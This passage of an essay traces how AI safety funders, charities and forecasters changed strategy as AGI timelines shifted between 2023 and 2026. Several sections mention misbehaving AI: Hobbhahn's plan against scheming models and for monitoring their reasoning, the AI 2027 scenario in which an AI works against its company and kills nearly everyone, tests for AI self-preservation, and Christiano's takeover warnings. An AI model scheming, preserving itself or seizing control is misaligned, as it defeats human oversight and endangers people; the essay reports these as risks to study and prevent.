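Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, published her dissent in a footnote to the announcement. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium and long term, and she expected more from persuading scientists and decision-makers at AI companies than from substantial regulation in the next one to three years. On regulation, 2024 went much as she expected. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) reported less appetite for AI safety policy than in 2023. The Senate forums led to no meaningful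 legislation that year, and California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made developers assess risks before deploying their models.

### Karnofsky leaves the funder's top job

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, also moved closer to the people making decisions about AI. In February 2023 he announced, in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety*, that he would spend at least three months working directly on AI safety. He started with safety standards, under which companies would agree not to build or deploy systems that outside tests showed to be too dangerous. He said he chose them because some AI companies were interested in adopting them.

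Holden Karnofsky did not go back to running Open Philanthropy, but in July 2023 he stayed on as its director of AI strategy, working only on AI (Karnofsky, 2023, *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*). The following April, *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* (Berger, 2024) announced that he was moving to the foreign-policy think tank, where he planned to study which AI capabilities could raise the risk of catastrophe and how to spot them early. Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife Cari Tuna provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, welcomed Karnofsky's original move to AI work, saying he thought the field was badly short of people with Karnofsky's knowledge and that "the need is urgent".

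### Open Philanthropy's money

Open Philanthropy's spending did not rise steadily as forecasts shortened. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis of 107 grants made up to about 2021, found that annual giving had been growing by roughly $9 million a year and projected that it would reach $105 million in 2025, in 2020 dollars. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder had been a large donor to the same causes, so many more projects needed Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to work on the long-term future, including AI, while it decided how much to raise its standards for funding. The pause was unrelated to timelines, and *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) announced its end in January.

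The figures available for later years cover different things, so they are comparable only within a column:

| Year | Technical research, without evaluations and benchmarks | All technical research | Technical research, security and field-building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $62 million | – | – |
| 2023 | $43 million | – | – |
| 2024 | $11 million (projected) | $46 million | $168 million |
| 2025 | – | $157 million | $351 million |
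| 2026 | – | – | over $1 billion (expected) |

The first column comes from an outside tally of grants. The other columns come from *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) and *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), which Open Philanthropy published under its new name, Coefficient Giving.

In the two years after ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy cut its spending on most kinds of technical research. Part of the drop reflects a shift in research topics, since in 2024 it spent about $25 million on better tests of what AI agents can do. But Berger concluded that technical spending that year had still been "too slow". He blamed trouble hiring senior staff and disappointment with earlier grants, and admitted that his organisation had been slow to notice how better AI was changing the value of technical work.

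Ajeya Cotra, who had managed Open Philanthropy's technical grants, chose in 2024 to concentrate on tracking AI capabilities and planning for the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within a few years. Open Philanthropy searched for a senior outsider to replace her, failed to find one, and gave the job to Peter Favaloro late that year. The transition was awkward in the short run because it took an experienced person away from grants that would be more urgent if transformative AI arrived soon.

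In early 2025 Favaloro's team invited proposals for technical research and offered at least $40 million. Technical giving more than tripled that year, to $157 million across more than 200 grants. The main reason Berger gave was that researchers could now test real models for long-predicted dangers, such as an AI acting to preserve itself, and then try out remedies. Ord's point about nearsightedness supports this, since researchers could see much more of the threat by 2025 and specific research was therefore worth more. This would be a reason for more technical research even if AGI were twenty years away, as long as AGI turned out to resemble the models of 2025.

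Timelines also mattered. In March 2025 Berger called it an open question whether Open Philanthropy should advise its main donors to spend significantly faster. A year later he wrote that people with short timelines had made much more accurate predictions than he had. He had begun each of the last few years half expecting progress to slow, but it had not. By then his colleague Claire Zabel was building a team to plan for transformative AI arriving within a few years. When Coefficient Giving explained its billion-dollar year in 2026, it cited both shorter timelines and a wave of new donors it expected. It reasoned that the field could use their money well only if organisations had already grown.

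Longview Philanthropy, a smaller funder, expanded too. It directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice what it directed in 2024, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

Field-building grew, even though recruits take time to become useful. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring safety researchers with mentors. The first cohort had five fellows. By early 2026 MATS was running several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and admitting 4–7% of applicants. This training takes months, so it can be useful even if AGI is only a few years away, which is hard to say of a doctorate. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, though with such strict selection, some of them would probably have entered the field without the programme.

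### 80,000 Hours narrows its advice

80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity within effective altruism, had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but still published research and interviews on many others, including nuclear war, pandemics and factory farming. In March 2025, it announced that it would focus its new work on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well (80,000 Hours, 2025). It thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have said five years before, and it saw a chance to influence AGI before laws and norms were settled.

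The charity stopped nearly all research into careers unrelated to AI, did less to build the effective altruism movement, and did not expect to publish new articles on topics unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future. Existing articles stayed online but were featured less prominently. The job board kept listing roles outside AI but set a higher bar for them, and the general career guide went ahead as a book. Biosecurity remained in scope where AI might make biological risks worse. The change was small for the charity's advisers, who already prioritised people interested in AI, but larger for the podcast.

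Many objectors agreed that AI was important. One, who worked on AI full-time, thought a charity that attracts people who want to do good in general should not commit entirely to a single cause. Another argued that if transformative AI was five years away, the world needed experts on nuclear war and pandemics to be at their best right then, whether or not they believed the forecast. She wanted 80,000 Hours to launch the AGI work under a separate name. A student organiser at the University of Chicago expected to stop sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours for advice. Staff replied that they had considered a separate website and might still build one, but that the existing site did not reflect how urgent they thought AI was. Another commenter found the new position more honest than an appearance of openness.

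The most practical objection came from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who asked 80,000 Hours to state publicly, in advance, what would make it return to its broader mission, such as investment in AI falling below a set amount or models failing a chosen benchmark by 2030. The charity had said only that it planned to identify warning signs and that its threshold for changing course would be reasonably high. The request was fair, because without published conditions an organisation can always move its date and keep its strategy. In 2026 the charity changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade" in its *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), but kept the strategy. A ten-year horizon may well justify the same focus, but outsiders have no published standard to check that against.

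### A plan for 2027

Short timelines changed research plans as well as funding and staffing. Marius Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), he asked what a company should do if it believed it would build AGI by 2027, was willing to follow any safety plan, and would accept a delay of at most three months. Hobbhahn gave 2027 as his median for AI that could replace a top researcher at a leading AI company. He thought that even people with later medians should give such a timeline more than a 10% chance, and that this was enough to require a plan.

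He assumed no scientific breakthrough in alignment and no major treaty, only better versions of existing tools. Under those conditions, he wanted companies, at a minimum, to prevent anyone from stealing the model, and he wanted the first AI that greatly sped up alignment research not to be *scheming*, meaning secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to cooperate. People could then use that AI to do perhaps a century's worth of safety research in under a year.

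Hobbhahn sorted measures into two layers. The first holds what he considered indispensable:

- keeping the AI's written reasoning readable and true to what it is actually doing
- monitoring its reasoning and actions
- limiting the harm it could do if it were scheming
- learning how scheming arises
- building better tests
- improving security

The second layer held important work that he ranked below the first, including better training methods, openness about companies' safety plans, a safety-first culture, and fundamental research such as work on understanding what happens inside a model. He wanted that research to continue, but he thought solving the fundamentals first was "too risky of a bet" with two or three years left. Within the first layer, the strictest security recommendations would probably take longer than that to carry out in full, so companies had to choose among them and start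 at once on those with long lead times.

Hobbhahn's plan nearly reversed MIRI's 2014 reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein had concentrated on problems that people could not safely leave to AI, whereas Hobbhahn planned to leave most of the research to AI and spend the remaining time making sure it could be trusted to do it. His plan offered few alternatives if the AI could not be trusted.

The first reply to Hobbhahn's post pointed out that he had left out governments. The commenter thought it reasonable to assume that governments would not react in time, but wanted a second plan in case they did. It would include demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, briefings for senior officials, preparations for emergencies, and ready-made proposals for checking that countries were keeping an agreement. The commenter noted that ChatGPT had drawn the American government into AI far more than many people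 expected. MIRI and Hobbhahn both took early AGI seriously, but their plans were very different because MIRI saw little hope in technical work without a halt to AI development, while Hobbhahn assumed there would be no halt.

### What *AI 2027* forecast

In April 2025 a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, published the best-known account of what short timelines might look like. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told the story month by month, with an invented company called OpenBrain in the lead. AI speeds up the company's algorithmic research by half in early 2026, and then passes four milestones in 2027:

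| Milestone | Meaning | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the job of the best human coder in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the same for every intellectual task in AI research | August |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is vastly better than the best human at AI research | November |
| Artificial superintelligence | Is much better than the best human at every intellectual task | December |

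China steals one of OpenBrain's models, which narrows the company's lead. Staff then find signs that the newest AI is working against them, and a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to slow down. In one ending they keep racing, and by 2030 the AI has killed nearly everyone. In the other they switch to a safer design, which works.

The group presented the scenario as a prediction and recommended neither ending. They wrote the hopeful one partly so that readers would not think them certain of disaster. Lifland told Filan (2026), in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that they had tried to write a version in which the world slows down for long enough to be confident of success, but could not make the politics believable. The hopeful ending therefore depends on a slowdown of a few months being enough. He also expected many details to be wrong, and gave the particular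 goals they had assigned to the AI perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

When *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). They called 2027 the most likely single year, but did not say that AGI would probably arrive by then. A forecaster can give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still put most of the probability on later years. The supporting *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) found a "substantial chance" of superhuman coders by 2027, assuming no catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious disruption to supplies.

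A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* found the scenario's title very odd because, by the forecasters' own medians, 2027 would probably pass without superhuman coders, which would discredit the warning just before people needed it. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group began writing, and Lifland told Filan that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting. This explains the date but doesn't answer the criticism, because far more people see a title than read a note about medians.

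Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of AGI was 2060 in 2021, 2050 in 2022, 2038 in January 2024 and 2031 by publication. He attributes much of this change to AI doing better on tests than he had predicted, but he thinks his move from 2038 to 2035 came at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines.

### Three forecasters, three answers

People who had studied AI timelines for hundreds of hours disagreed. In November 2023, Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues compared forecasts in *AI Timelines* for when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13, and Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil's was 40.

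Kokotajlo and Cotra both used Cotra's computation-based forecasting method. Kokotajlo thought a model could learn nearly everything from short tasks that took little computation, followed by a small amount of training on long tasks. Cotra had come to accept much of that view, but she thought models were still poor at learning from examples in their prompts and too likely to fail on unusual inputs. Useful products had also arrived about two years later than she had pictured. She expected growth in computation to slow within a few years, once companies had bought the readily available chips and had to wait for new factories. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would more likely than not arrive before that slowdown.

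Erdil doubted the method itself, giving a 50% chance that, thirty years on, a model based on computation would turn out to have captured most of what mattered. He said he would roughly agree with Cotra if he could be sure of that. But if scaling failed, he saw no other clear route to AGI and would expect a long wait. The 27-year gap between their forecasts therefore came mostly from how much each trusted this kind of model, and new data about chips or benchmarks could settle only part of that disagreement.

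A later reviewer of *AI Timelines* judged that progress had been substantially faster than in the median scenario of Erdil, who gave the longest forecast, and that Kokotajlo's expectations for 2024 had been somewhat too aggressive. In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Erdil put his median for the full automation of remote work at about 20 years. He noted that most people in AI, including many of his colleagues, expected it much sooner. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thought AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything in two or three years, while economists such as William Nordhaus thought it might take more than a century.

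## Late 2025 to 2026: forecasts reverse twice and the case for hedging is argued

Short timelines spread widely in early 2025, after OpenAI released o1 and o3, its first models trained to reason at length before answering. In the second half of the year, forecasts lengthened. Rob Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recalled that people ended up expecting transformative AI later than they had before those models came out.

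Kokotajlo's forecasts show the change most clearly because he published them so often. By AGI he means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His median forecast for AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. By November it was around 2030 because, he said, events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. Lifland's median went from 2031 to 2035 over the same months, partly because he had corrected errors in the group's forecasting model.

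In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research lengthened his forecast because AI progress had sped up less than he expected. He relied on *time horizon*, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Horizons had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 210 days historically, but Greenblatt had thought it plausible that they would reach eight hours by mid-2025, and they did not. He cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

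| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | Around 2030 | 2035 |
| Start of 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |

Newspapers exaggerated the change. The AI Futures Project complained that several had compared its old most likely year, 2027, with a new median forecast, which made a delay of under three years look longer.

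In early 2026, 80,000 Hours also pushed back its date by dropping "by 2030" from its strategy page. According to a footnote, which gives no percentages, the charity now considers arrival between 2030 and 2035 more likely than arrival by 2030, but puts the probability of each below half. When the page changed, the evidence had already begun to point to an earlier date.

### Coding agents and a faster forecast

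In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they needed another decade. Two months later, after trying new ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, credits Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with the change. The models had become less likely to fail at each step. If a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets 99% of steps right finishes 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right finishes 90% of the time. Wiblin knew of no progress on the abilities that sceptics called essential, such as learning continually on the job.

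In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward the forecast date of an *automated coder*, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Kokotajlo now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months, where the group had assumed 5.5. He also shortened the tasks an automated coder must handle with 80% reliability, from ones that take a person three years to ones that take one year, because a newer Claude model had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, so on a steady trend roughly a third of the change in his forecast came from a new guess about what the milestone requires.

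By August the AI Futures Project preferred to extrapolate *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If u is the uplift now, U the uplift at the milestone and d the time in which u − 1 doubles, then

time remaining = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Kokotajlo's estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months, which give 21 months, or about May 2028. But nobody knew u. A METR study had measured it at between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people keen on AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, who may well overrate their tools, reported about 4. The date moves to spring 2029 if u is 1.2, and to autumn 2027 if u is 4. Kokotajlo took some confidence from similar dates in forecasts based on time horizons and company revenue, though the same few people had chosen the inputs for all three methods.

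In a new estimate published in November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused around 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expected that scenario's superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. As recently as August, Kokotajlo had given that milestone a 50% chance of being reached before 2029.

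The revision rests on evidence that outsiders cannot check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In August, the AI Futures Project had found that AI's contribution to research lagged further behind *AI 2027* than its other measures did. Some of the swing to five months ahead must reflect a new way of estimating that contribution.

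### Wiblin's doubts, five months on

Wiblin recorded his review on 3 July, before METR's assessment. He moved his own forecast about a year closer. He said he would be shocked to see fully automated AI research in 2026, could imagine it in 2027, and found it plausible in 2028.

One reason was Anthropic's revenue, which reached an annual rate of $47 billion in May and made it less likely that investors would stop paying for larger models. He also largely withdrew an earlier suggestion that more than half of AI's gains in 2025 might have come from longer, increasingly expensive reasoning, after Redwood Research found that AI still cost about 3% of what a person would on METR's tasks.

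He found Anthropic's figures on its own research less persuasive. Claude wrote 80% of the code the company merged, and each employee shipped eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions this implied coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Anthropic also reported that, in cases it had picked where its staff thought they had gone wrong, its Mythos model suggested a better research direction than they had 64% of the time. Where the staff thought they had chosen well, the figure was 20%.

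Wiblin still saw a real chance that the transition would take until the mid-2030s, for four main reasons. Nobody knew how many different skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people. Current methods might never produce some necessary ability, such as original insight or learning from few examples. Training on problems with checkable answers might not help much with messier work. And a company that automated its whole staff might only double the speed of its research, because the supply of chips would limit its AI researchers. He added that computing power would probably grow more slowly after about 2030, once AI was already using a huge share of the world's chips.

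Later results have weakened two of these. In July Wiblin was a little surprised that AI had not done more in mathematics. Within months it had solved some of the subject's most famous open problems. That makes it harder to argue that these systems cannot do original work, although mathematics is where they have the clearest feedback. On chips, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns. People were still involved in the work, however, and a chip shortage might matter more once labour was nearly free. Wiblin had also taken comfort from signs that Anthropic's progress had returned to its old rate after a jump with Mythos. He warned that he had only two data points, and METR's finding of a doubled pace has since superseded them.

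His doubt about messy work has held up best. An AI manager running a café in Stockholm spent $16,000 of its $18,000 in two months and ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that could not cook them. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues asked models to design new tests of AI (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to study is a large part of research, so this result matters for forecasting when AI can do the whole job.

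### A sudden drop in loss

Later that month, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining but before any further training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the 13 models, which OpenAI had tested on its own code. The loss, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

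The LessWrong user gw (2026) offered a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This probably explains much of the speedup. But if the steep stretch lasted nine months, averaging its gains over those months and the two slow years still gives about 0.06 a year, more than twice the earlier rate.

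Broad measures of finished models' capabilities show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Until the cause of the mismatch is known, the drop in loss is weaker evidence about AGI than a factor of seven suggests.

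### The case for planning around early arrival

Someone who thinks AGI will most likely arrive in the 2030s can still focus mainly on preparing for it to arrive by 2028. People who recommend this argue that if AGI comes soon, few others will have time to help, so each person's work counts for more, as in Cotton-Barratt's first model. They add that early AGI would probably resemble today's systems, so research on those systems would apply to it. They also think plans made for 2028 are easier to revise than plans made for 2040, because a group that expected AGI in 2040 would have no time left to change course if it came early.

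The strength of the first argument depends on how many people would otherwise join later, which nobody knows. The second assumes that early AGI would come from current methods. This seems likely if AGI arrives in 2028, but the argument does not show that anyone can make those methods safe in time.

The third overlooks work that has to happen in sequence. A field can switch to patient plans later, but it will have lost years of progress on them. Suppose the field stops training newcomers until 2030, when it becomes clear that AGI was not imminent. If training takes five years, the next experts arrive in 2035. 80,000 Hours now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive in the period ending that year than by 2030. Some international agreements also need years of preparation, which more money cannot shorten.

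Which timeline to plan for also depends on the overall level of risk. If AI will probably turn out fine, most of the danger comes from it arriving unusually early, when nobody is ready, so people who want to prevent a catastrophe should focus on that case. If an early arrival would almost certainly end in disaster, they may do more good by preparing for a later one, where their work has a chance of succeeding. Two people with the same timelines can therefore reasonably choose opposite plans if they disagree about the risk.

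### Forethought's estimates

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. In the 2027 scenario, an American company leads, governments have barely adapted, and progress afterwards is very fast. In the 2035 scenario, the world has had a decade to get used to AI at roughly today's level, and China might be ahead. In the 2045 scenario, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead, and progress is probably slower.

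Work against an AI takeover is worth the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of the future if no takeover happens. People who favour short timelines usually discuss only the reduction in risk. Forethought's two authors, Mia and Will, also tried to estimate the value. They treated it as the chance of a nearly ideal future, and broke that chance into four steps, each assuming that the earlier ones had gone well:

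| Chance of | Mia: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | Will: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of moral reflection or bargaining | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
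| Value as Forethought gives it | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

(Mia's inputs for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16.) On these figures, preventing a takeover in 2035 is worth 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as preventing one in 2027. So someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should prefer to work on the 2027 scenario only if they could cut the risk there by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points.

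Nearly all of that advantage comes from the third and fourth rows. With only the first two, 2035 is ahead by about 4% on Mia's numbers and 6% on Will's. Mia called her figures for the other two "illegible guesses", and Will felt especially unsure about the fourth. Both conceded that they could easily have put the short timeline first if they had made the estimates on a different day. They thought the idea of counting the future's value mattered more than the numbers, which seems right.

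More time can also help the effective altruism community reduce risk further. Researchers train other researchers, donors invest or recruit more donors, and earlier results show which projects to drop. Forethought put the community's past growth at 10% to 25% a year. Over the eight years from 2027 to 2035, the lower rate roughly doubles its resources and the higher one multiplies them by six, so this argument too depends heavily on a guess about growth. In a slower transition, the community might also be able to use large numbers of AI systems that are capable researchers but still under control. But governments and companies would also have more time to act, which would leave less risk for the community to remove.

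Forethought concluded that experienced people who can start at once should probably focus on the possibility that advanced AI arrives early, because skilled people would then be scarce and new recruits would come too late. It advised funders to focus on dates closer to 2035, since nobody could spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027. It said people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, should plan for more than ten years.

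The analysis deliberately leaves out how likely each date is. Someone who thinks arrival is twice as likely around 2027 as around 2035 has a reason to prefer 2027 that outweighs a factor of 1.5. After METR's assessment in November, more people held that view than when Forethought published.

Toby Ord, whose 2014 essay had recommended patience, argues in *Broad timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to narrow the date much, and that people should plan for the whole range. Planning for the whole range suits a community better than an individual. A researcher inside an AI company and a school student can agree about timelines and still do best by preparing for different years.

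### Trying to buy time

In 2026 people who expected AGI soon increasingly recommended slowing its development. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the frontier*, a statement calling for an international effort to build the technical and political tools for managing the speed of AI development. The signatories did not ask for an immediate halt. In July Wiblin, who had declined to sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause, thought the benefits of slowing down nearly outweighed the drawbacks.

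Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, became more alarmed over the year. In March, he wrote in a personal capacity that "1–4 year timelines are consistent with existing trends", and that no strong quantitative evidence remained against transformative AI coming soon. In November, he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said in an interview that month that a takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

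The companies' chief scientists discussed how a slowdown might work. Pachocki proposed that each company set limits based partly on loss, and cross a limit only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve in reply and agreed that companies must avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. But he saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit, because loss is measured before the later training that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay under the limit and still build something far more capable.

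The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July, goes much further. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of its text, describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. In the plan, the United States and China take joint control of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them into data centres each side can inspect. From the early 2030s, they raise a shared ceiling on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts, keep those systems in secure data centres, and put them to work on alignment. Around 2040, once people are confident the AI is safe, they give it final control over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human governments continue to make policy.

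The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country hiding the rest would need more than ten years to build a decisive weapon with them. If either figure is much too high, the agreement would not protect anyone. When the same group wrote *AI 2027*, it could not make the politics of a long slowdown believable. This plan solves that problem partly by assuming that American leaders make only good decisions.

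Plan A requires work that people who expect AGI soon have often put off. Alexander says the technology for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to get ready, and both countries would need officials and scientists who understood it. Forethought had listed building up AI safety in China among the projects that are valuable mainly if timelines are longer, but under Plan A that work would have to start almost immediately.
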